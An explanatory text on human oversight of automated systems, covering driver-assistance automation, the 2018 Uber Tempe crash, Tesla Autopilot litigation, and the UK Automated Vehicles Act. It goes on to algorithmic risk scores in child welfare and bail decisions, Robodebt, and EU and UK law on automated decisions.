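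The drop in escalations doesn't necessarily mean that drivers became more attentive, because the sensor measured force on the wheel and drivers learned to apply that force without paying attention. About half of the reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention, and the European Union has required distraction warnings in all newly registered cars since July 2026. But a camera won't detect all inattention, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

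Another approach gives the driver more to do by letting her make small steering corrections without switching the automation off, as some cars do. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of such cars were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. This is only what they said they would do, and they may differ from other drivers in other ways.

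### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

IIHS (2024) found little sign in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes. Such a benefit might have made the distraction acceptable. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

One of the results seems at first to contradict him. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the institute, compared police-reported crash rates for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars with neither. For cars that also had Nissan's partial automation, the reduction was 62%.

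But the apparent benefit of the automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom switch it on. A feature can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights are a likely candidate, because the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark. In BMWs, partial automation did not significantly reduce crashes where a car left its lane, the only kind Cicchino could examine.

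The records don't show whether the automation was on at the moment of a crash, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The cars were between five and eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. That system leaves the driver in charge and steps in when she fails, so it doesn't depend on her watching a machine.

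### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Uber had designed the system to drive the route without help, but it was still in development, and the operator's job was much like that of a level 2 driver.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 kilometres an hour) when its sensors detected the pedestrian.

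| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle and expects it to stay still | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
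| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

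The software's design had already failed before the safety driver looked up. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The engineers had also added a one-second delay before braking to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

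Uber's managers had made the operator's job harder. About five months earlier, they had cut the crew from two people to one. They rarely looked at recordings from the cameras facing the operators, which would have shown operators using phones. The company had no safety division. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing in the middle of the block.

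The operator had too little time to serve as a backup in the way the design assumed. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' most urgent scenarios needed 2.25 seconds to take over. Even an immediate alert would probably have come too late for her to avoid the collision. The design could work only if she spotted the danger before the software did, which meant watching the road continuously throughout her shift.

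After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept the factory-fitted braking on, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. An alert three seconds into Vasquez's last glance would have sounded about three seconds before impact. On the NTSB's figures, she would have had only about one second after that to brake fully. But she had already looked down for three seconds or more several times in the previous minutes, so earlier alerts would have reached a supervisor, who could have called her in.

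### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, despite having little control over what it did. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

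One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which led them to the wrong conclusion. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident.

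The legal aftermath in Tempe looks similar. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Scripps News reports, but did not charge Uber. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she received three years of supervised probation under a plea agreement.

The comparison is imperfect because the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, while Vasquez was watching television. She could have stopped the car if she had been looking, so it is hard to say that she was blamed for something outside her control. Elish's idea works better as a criticism of who else escaped punishment. The NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and found that people are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. If many ordinary people would become distracted in the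 same job, punishing one of them does little to protect the next pedestrian, whereas the company could have changed the job before the crash, as it did afterward.

### A jury divides the blame

A civil court can split responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

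In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death in a case about the operation of Autopilot.

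Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and so overrode the car's control of its speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing had led them to trust the system too much. Both accounts can be true, because McGee knew he was not looking at the road, and Tesla had chosen the system's name and decided where it would work.

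Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending on 9 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). That day, the Chamber and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because they think it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

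Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects in particular to the $200 million in punitive damages, since the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak on its own, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave recklessly even when someone else is mostly at fault for the crash. The foundation's stronger claim is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Whether that is true depends on the evidence about what the company knew.

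Federal regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has expanded its investigation of how Tesla's driver assistance performs in poor visibility. It is now an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a stage Electrek describes as one step from a forced recall.

### When the car asks for advice

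Driverless taxis reverse the level 2 arrangement. The software drives and watches the road, and a person helps on request. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, says its cars can send remote staff a question and camera images, for instance when cones block a lane. The staff member answers the question or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to use the suggestion.

Remote assistance avoids two of the worst features of a takeover. Nobody has to stay alert for hours in case something happens, and the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits, so the person may have longer to understand the scene. Like other forms of deferral, it depends on the software detecting that it needs help. Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg, but treated each new classification as good enough to act on until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A remote adviser could have helped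 only if the engineers had programmed the software to slow down and ask for help when its classifications kept changing.

Companies publish little about how often their cars need remote help. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the taxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex city driving. At 3%, a fleet of 100 cars would need three advisers at any moment on average. But the average is a poor guide to staffing if many cars need help at once. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across part of the city, many Waymo cars sent requests for staff to confirm what they should do. Waymo said that the surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A car that stops to wait may be safe but still cause problems for the city, particularly if it blocks an ambulance.

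### Who is responsible under the UK's Act?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible for a vehicle's driving before a crash happens. It covers vehicles that can drive safely and legally without a person watching in case they need to intervene. The government may authorise such a vehicle only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act also requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

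The Act creates the role of "user-in-charge" for cars that may hand control back. This is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive it. While the car is driving itself, she is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding, but she is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car issues a "transition demand", she must take over within a set period, and she loses the immunity when the period ends. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. For journeys with no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi ride, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and respond to problems.

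This is a clearer division than the one the Florida jury had to work out six years after the crash, but it depends heavily on the length of the transition period. A period based on the average takeover time would make many slower drivers legally responsible for a car before they had control of it. Regulators would do better to base it on how long nearly everyone needs to take over safely, including someone absorbed in a film, but the simulator studies don't measure that well.

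The Act also leaves the legal position of level 2 drivers unchanged. They get no immunity because they have to monitor the road, and a safety operator in Vasquez's position would get none either. The Act does make it an offence for companies to promote an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to make people believe it can drive itself without monitoring. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

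## How do public agencies divide decisions between officials and algorithms?

Most public agencies that use an algorithm let it score or sort cases and leave the decision to an official. How much the official actually decides varies widely. Staff who screen reports of child neglect in Pittsburgh often depart from their algorithm's score, while Polish job-centre staff almost never changed theirs. Australia's government removed officials from routine checks of benefit debts, and then unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

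### What is different about a public decision

An official who refuses a benefit or opens an investigation uses a legal power. The law often leaves her some discretion, because nobody can write rules for every situation, and she is expected to look at the facts of each case. Her job therefore includes handling exceptions like Meehl's broken leg.

People also have fewer alternatives when a public agency makes the decision. A patient who distrusts a clinic may be able to get a second opinion elsewhere, but a parent can't choose a different child-welfare agency, and a defendant can't choose a different judge.

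Public agencies also have a hard time telling whether a decision was right. A child welfare agency that leaves a family alone may never learn that a child was harmed, and if it removes the child, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. People also disagree about how much risk justifies an investigation. Designers have to choose a measurable outcome for the algorithm to predict, such as whether a child later enters foster care, and an accurate prediction does not settle whether the agency should investigate.

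### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, staff must investigate all allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so the county does not use the tool to screen them. For the other calls, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator.

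*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how call screeners and their supervisors use a scoring tool. A screener takes the report, looks up the family in county records and makes a recommendation before she runs the tool. Her supervisor then reads the report along with the score and makes the final decision. The screener therefore forms her own view before seeing the score, as the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial were supposed to do, but the supervisor does not.

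The first version of the tool combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used county records, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history, public mental-health care and benefits. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest score in the family. If any child scored 18 or more on the foster-care model, the screen showed a "mandatory" label instead. The supervisor could still decline to investigate but had to document her reasons.

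The ACLU argues that design choices like these work as policy decisions. Showing the highest score is one example. If each child had a 10% chance of scoring 18 or more, independently of the others, a family with one child would have a 10% chance of getting the label and a family with four children a 34% chance. Siblings share much of their history, so the real difference is smaller, but larger families still get more chances at a high score. The county might have good reasons for this, since one child in danger is enough to justify a visit, but it is still a judgment about whom to investigate, and the screener can't see it in the score.

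### When the score was wrong

For more than a year, a technical fault gave the screeners some wrong scores. The software sometimes recorded a zero where the county had relevant records, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

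Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool.

However, staff did not follow the scores blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to get a visit whatever score was displayed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

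Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the families shown with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. Many of the families in this second group had fairly high correct scores too, so the figures don't show how many visits the fault caused. But this kind of error harms families when it leads to unnecessary visits, and staff showed little sign of noticing it except among the highest scores.

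"Wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have displayed. The screeners could open the same county records that the software had misread, so the study shows that they could make up for faulty data. It provides less evidence on whether they can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a family. Some independent evidence supports their judgment. Investigators, who did not see the score, visited the underscored families in the 11-to-15 group and found that more than half needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

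De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff still had the original records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. People who join later may not develop the same skill, and Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. The researchers also note that the tool gave no explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or busy screeners might have taken it as a reason not to open the records.

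### Who widens the racial gap?

Over half of the calls to Allegheny's agency involve a Black child, although about 13% of the county's population is Black. Critics feared that a model trained on such records would make the imbalance worse. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made using the tool with the decisions that would have resulted from investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points when staff used the tool, and would have been 20 points if the score alone had decided.

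The county then told the researchers that it had used different data for its own analysis, and sent them a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with these results.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
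| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding survived, but the corrected figures weaken the comparison. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff really made. On the new data, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 58% of children, while staff investigated about 47%, so a stricter cut-off would have been a fairer match. Even so, if the county had investigated only the children with the mandatory label, about a quarter of the total, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still well above 7.1.

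The new analysis also reversed the result on accuracy. In the original, the tool alone was more accurate than staff (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the new one it was less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is better. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what happened later, such as a foster placement or another report, but the decision to investigate can itself affect both.

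Interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest why they disagreed with the tool. Several thought it scored poor families too high because they use public services that leave records, while richer families see private therapists. They also complained that it ignored the allegation. In one case the researchers watched, a family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in investigating the home. Most staff said they did not decide by race. But because Black families in the county have more recorded contact with public services, discounting that contact would narrow the racial gap.

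*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The paper instead compares calls from before and after the tool was introduced, between 2010 and 2019. The racial gap in investigations was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. It shrank by 6 points among families with the highest scores, for whom the tool recommends an investigation by default. The gap in how often children were taken from home within three months also shrank, by 1.7 points in the paper's preferred analysis, although that estimate is less certain.

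These findings are compatible with Cheng's because they answer a different question. Staff using the tool may make fairer decisions than the tool would alone, and fairer decisions than they made before they had it. The first comparison matters to a county tempted to drop its screeners to save money, and the second to a county deciding whether to buy a tool.

It is less clear how much the tool narrowed the gap. Stapleton's figures show a drop of only 0.7 points, but they count children rather than calls and cover fewer years than those of Rittenhouse and colleagues. The yearly figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues show the gap narrowing sharply when the tool arrived and then partly widening again, except among high-risk calls. Two of that study's three authors helped to develop the tool, which is another reason to want an independent check.

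Some groups of children may be at greater risk, so a smaller gap is not necessarily a fairer one. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also compared children with the same estimated risk of future maltreatment, and found that the gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They had to measure maltreatment by later foster placements. If authorities remove Black children more readily in the same circumstances, this measure will overstate those children's risk and understate how unfair the gap is.

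### Does the score protect children?

The best evidence on this comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Across 4,681 cases, teams of about five social workers saw a risk score for some families and not for others. The teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Hospital records are a useful measure because the agency does not produce them.

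The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up a family's history quickly and left more time to discuss what had changed. Social workers also had a good reason not to follow the score too closely. The tool predicted only risk, while they could consider whether a visit would help. For example, a visit might lower one child's risk of serious harm from 30% to 28%, because the agency already knows the family, and another child's from 15% to 5%. Visiting the second child would prevent five times as much harm, even though the first has twice the risk.

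Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. This would be synergy in a real agency, but it is the weaker part of the study because the researchers had to model what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, which was not lawful or practical to test. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the trial also provides little evidence about the dispute in Allegheny.

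In another Colorado county, scores seemed to have little influence on teams' decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed videos of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with a score. They found only two decisions that a team changed in response to a high score. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and tended to explain away scores that differed from their own view.

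A score can't correct many of a team's mistakes if the team dismisses it whenever they disagree with it. But the researchers recorded these meetings soon after the tool's launch, and a score may affect what a team discusses even if nobody openly changes their mind. The highest score in this county, 20, meant a 35% chance that the child would leave home within two years. About two in three such children would stay, so a team could reasonably decline to treat a 20 as decisive.

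### A risk score for judges

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues also ran a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, predicts whether the person will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that a fixed formula then combines these predictions with local conditions, such as how much risk the county accepts, and recommends bail or a bond. In the trial, the judge received the assessment in a random selection of hearings.

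If the judge sets bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the assessment partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the assessment, the judge gives bonds to 700, of whom 100 cause trouble and 600 don't. With it, she gives bonds to 720, of whom 105 cause trouble and 615 don't. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well on a bond, but the number should be about the same in both. So with the assessment, the judge sets needless bail for about 15 fewer people and gives bonds to 5 more who cause trouble.

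In the real trial, the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to her, though this comparison is less exact because the researchers could only calculate a range for cases where the formula recommended a bond and the judge set bail.

An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that the assessment made her more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, so it may have widened an existing difference between the sexes. It did not substantially change differences by race. The analysis also suggested that the recommendations were too harsh unless a county gives great weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.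 That weight is a political choice, and it was already built into the formula before the judge saw the case.

This evidence comes from one county and, in the published analyses, essentially one judge, so it can't establish how judges in general respond. But *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, also concludes that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

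### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials could do harm with a fair algorithm if they followed it only when it confirmed their prejudices. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this "selective adherence". In their experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone when it fitted a stereotype of that person's ethnic group. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

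The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find the effect. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence in these experiments still comes only from ordinary citizens.

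In a study of bail in Kentucky, described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff discretion narrowed the racial gap the tool would have produced. Whether discretion makes decisions fairer seems to depend on who has it and what they know about the case.

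### Two failures of division

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the check by an official. The government had long compared the income people reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records, and used the results to pick out cases for staff to examine. In 2015 it began to automate the process. When a person did not supply old payslips or other evidence, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

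Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income while claiming. The software would average her pay over all 26 fortnights of the year and calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. An official who opened the file or rang her employer could have found the error quickly. Instead, she would have to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from years ago, and she could not take her claim to another agency.

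Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by dividing people's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. Australian law based these benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average could not establish a debt. When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". The scheme used no machine learning, and better prediction would not have fixed it. Staff checks would have helped only if staff had been free to reject the averaging.

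From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could get, and those in the third group could expect very little. Staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They had little time to question the profiles, and some feared that their superiors would object.

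The low override rate could mean that the profiles were nearly always right, but if 10% were wrong, staff corrected at most about 6% of the errors. In Allegheny, supervisors declined to investigate about a fifth of the children with the mandatory label, although overriding the label took more effort than accepting it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because the government had not specified in statute what data the system could use. The government dropped the system the following year.

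### Is human oversight a false comfort?

Legislators have often required a person to oversee the algorithms that government agencies use. Ben Green, a researcher in technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this makes things worse. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. His first objection is that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at spotting an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right.

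Green's second objection is that the rule gives agencies a reason to adopt tools they should have rejected. An agency can answer any complaint about bias by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the managers who bought the tool or the company that sold it. This is the public-sector version of Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt it. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

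Defenders of human oversight can point to the studies in Allegheny and Colorado. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from the faulty scores that staff need to be free to contradict the tool, and they warn against full automation. Grimon and Mills present their trial as evidence that human oversight can make decisions more effective and fairer. Their trial came after Green's review and is stronger than most of the research he could draw on.

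This evidence weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it gives little support to a general requirement that they do so. The successful teams had the original records, information the model lacked, experience of deciding without the model, and colleagues to talk to. The Polish staff had the same formal power to disagree but hardly used it. So Green seems right that agencies should have to produce evidence that their own arrangement works. Testing can also lead an agency to abandon a model, as Amsterdam did with one for detecting welfare fraud.

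Another reason to keep an official, even one who catches no errors, is that claimants may want someone who will listen to them and can be made to give reasons. An official who has no time to read the file, or no authority to change the result, can't offer that either.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

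The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

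The same reasoning could apply to a public agency that gets scores from a supplier. It would probably cover a system like Poland's, because staff there accepted nearly every result. Allegheny is outside the EU, but a similar tool in the EU would be a harder case, because Allegheny's staff use the score but often depart from it. The judgment does not specify how often an official has to disagree with the score before the decision counts as the official's own.

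Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The duty was due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

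Awareness may not be enough, as the trained doctors in Pakistan found when they received flawed advice. A separate article requires agencies using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is closer to what helped in Allegheny, although an official with all three can still fail if she has too many files to review in the time available.

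Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also lets organisations automate more kinds of decision, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

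Courts and regulators will have to work out what "meaningful" means in practice. Override rates are easy to measure but, like doctors' rates of agreement with an AI, they don't show whether staff reject the right results. An agency could test this by planting errors in the scores of old files, much as the Pakistani researchers did with the doctors' advice. It would have to run the test at the normal pace of work, because an official who catches every error with an hour per file may catch very few with five minutes.

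## What must designers learn about the place where the system will be used?

Designers must learn how people at a site already make the decision, and what they could do with the AI's output. An AI that is accurate in tests can still fail because the room is dark, the internet is slow or the nurse who sees the warning isn't allowed to order treatment. Designers can find out most of this before launch, but no single method reveals all of it.

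### Context of use

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard on usability, defines the context of use as the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. The environment covers technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings. The older edition, ISO (1998), listed "equipment" instead of "resources". The newer term is broader and can include staff time. Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a feature of the product, so a supplier can't establish that a program is usable without saying who used it, for what and where.

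A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2014), sets out what a written description of the context should contain, including the user groups and their characteristics, goals and tasks. ISO's draft revision has a heading for how the current context relates to the intended one. This relationship is worth recording because, as Dekker and Woods argued, a new machine changes the work around it.

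A description based on the hospital's written procedures may still be wrong. Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", how managers and designers think people do a job, from "work as done", how people actually do it. Suppose the procedure says that nurses enter each patient's temperature at the bedside, but the only computer is in the corridor, so they enter everyone's at the end of the round. An alarm that reads the record would get the numbers an hour late. The lung-scan alerts that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied were meant to get urgent scans read sooner, but they usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

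### What to find out, and how

The table uses an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as its example. The findings in the last column are invented.

| What designers need to know | Method most likely to reveal it | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what pressure | Observation, including on busy shifts | One doctor covers three wards at night |
| What users know that the AI doesn't | Interviews about past decisions | Nurses notice confusion before anyone records it |
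| What happens after an alert | Simulation | The nurse spends ten minutes looking for a doctor |
| Who can act on it | Task analysis | The nurse who sees the alert can't prescribe antibiotics |
| How common the condition is locally | Silent trial | Sepsis is half as common as in the developer's data |
| What users are blamed for | Confidential interviews | Staff get into trouble for missed alerts but not for needless tests |

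Interviews work better when they focus on one real case. A nurse may recite the guideline if a designer asks how she recognises sepsis, but if he asks about a patient she saw last Tuesday, she can describe what she noticed, when she began to worry and what would have changed her mind. The outcome may affect how she remembers the case, so it helps to observe some cases too.

*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which dermatologists did much better than a leading AI because they used the patient's history and other cues that weren't in the image. Designers could use interviews to identify such cues, then decide whether to give them to the AI or leave the cases that depend on them to the doctor.

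In a task analysis, designers break the job into steps and list who does each one, with what information and authority. A simulation then lets staff try the steps with an invented patient, so they can rehearse a rare emergency safely. As with the driving simulators, people who know they are in a test may react faster than they would on a real shift at four in the morning.

In a silent trial, the AI runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. The hospital learns how many alerts the AI would have given and how many would have been right, without any risk to patients from bad advice. To learn how staff would respond, it needs a small live trial, in which a few users act on the output under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report about such early studies, including how people used the system and what errors occurred. A study can meet these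 reporting requirements and still be badly designed. Li and colleagues also want the team to agree beforehand what the AI sees first, which cases go to a more senior person and when a person should override the output.

Designers can easily overlook blame because workflow diagrams don't show it. ISO prefers the term "use error" to "user error" to avoid implying that the user is responsible. Such errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings. Blame also affects the behavior that designers measure. A nurse who expects to be blamed only if she ignores a real alert will phone the doctor about every alert, and designers may conclude from the logs that she trusts the alarm when she is actually avoiding blame.

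In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) place these questions among the wider choices designers face, which they group into six elements: the sociotechnical context, assumptions about how people make decisions, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction between them, and evaluation. They advise designers to start with the context, including who has power over whom, before considering any technology.

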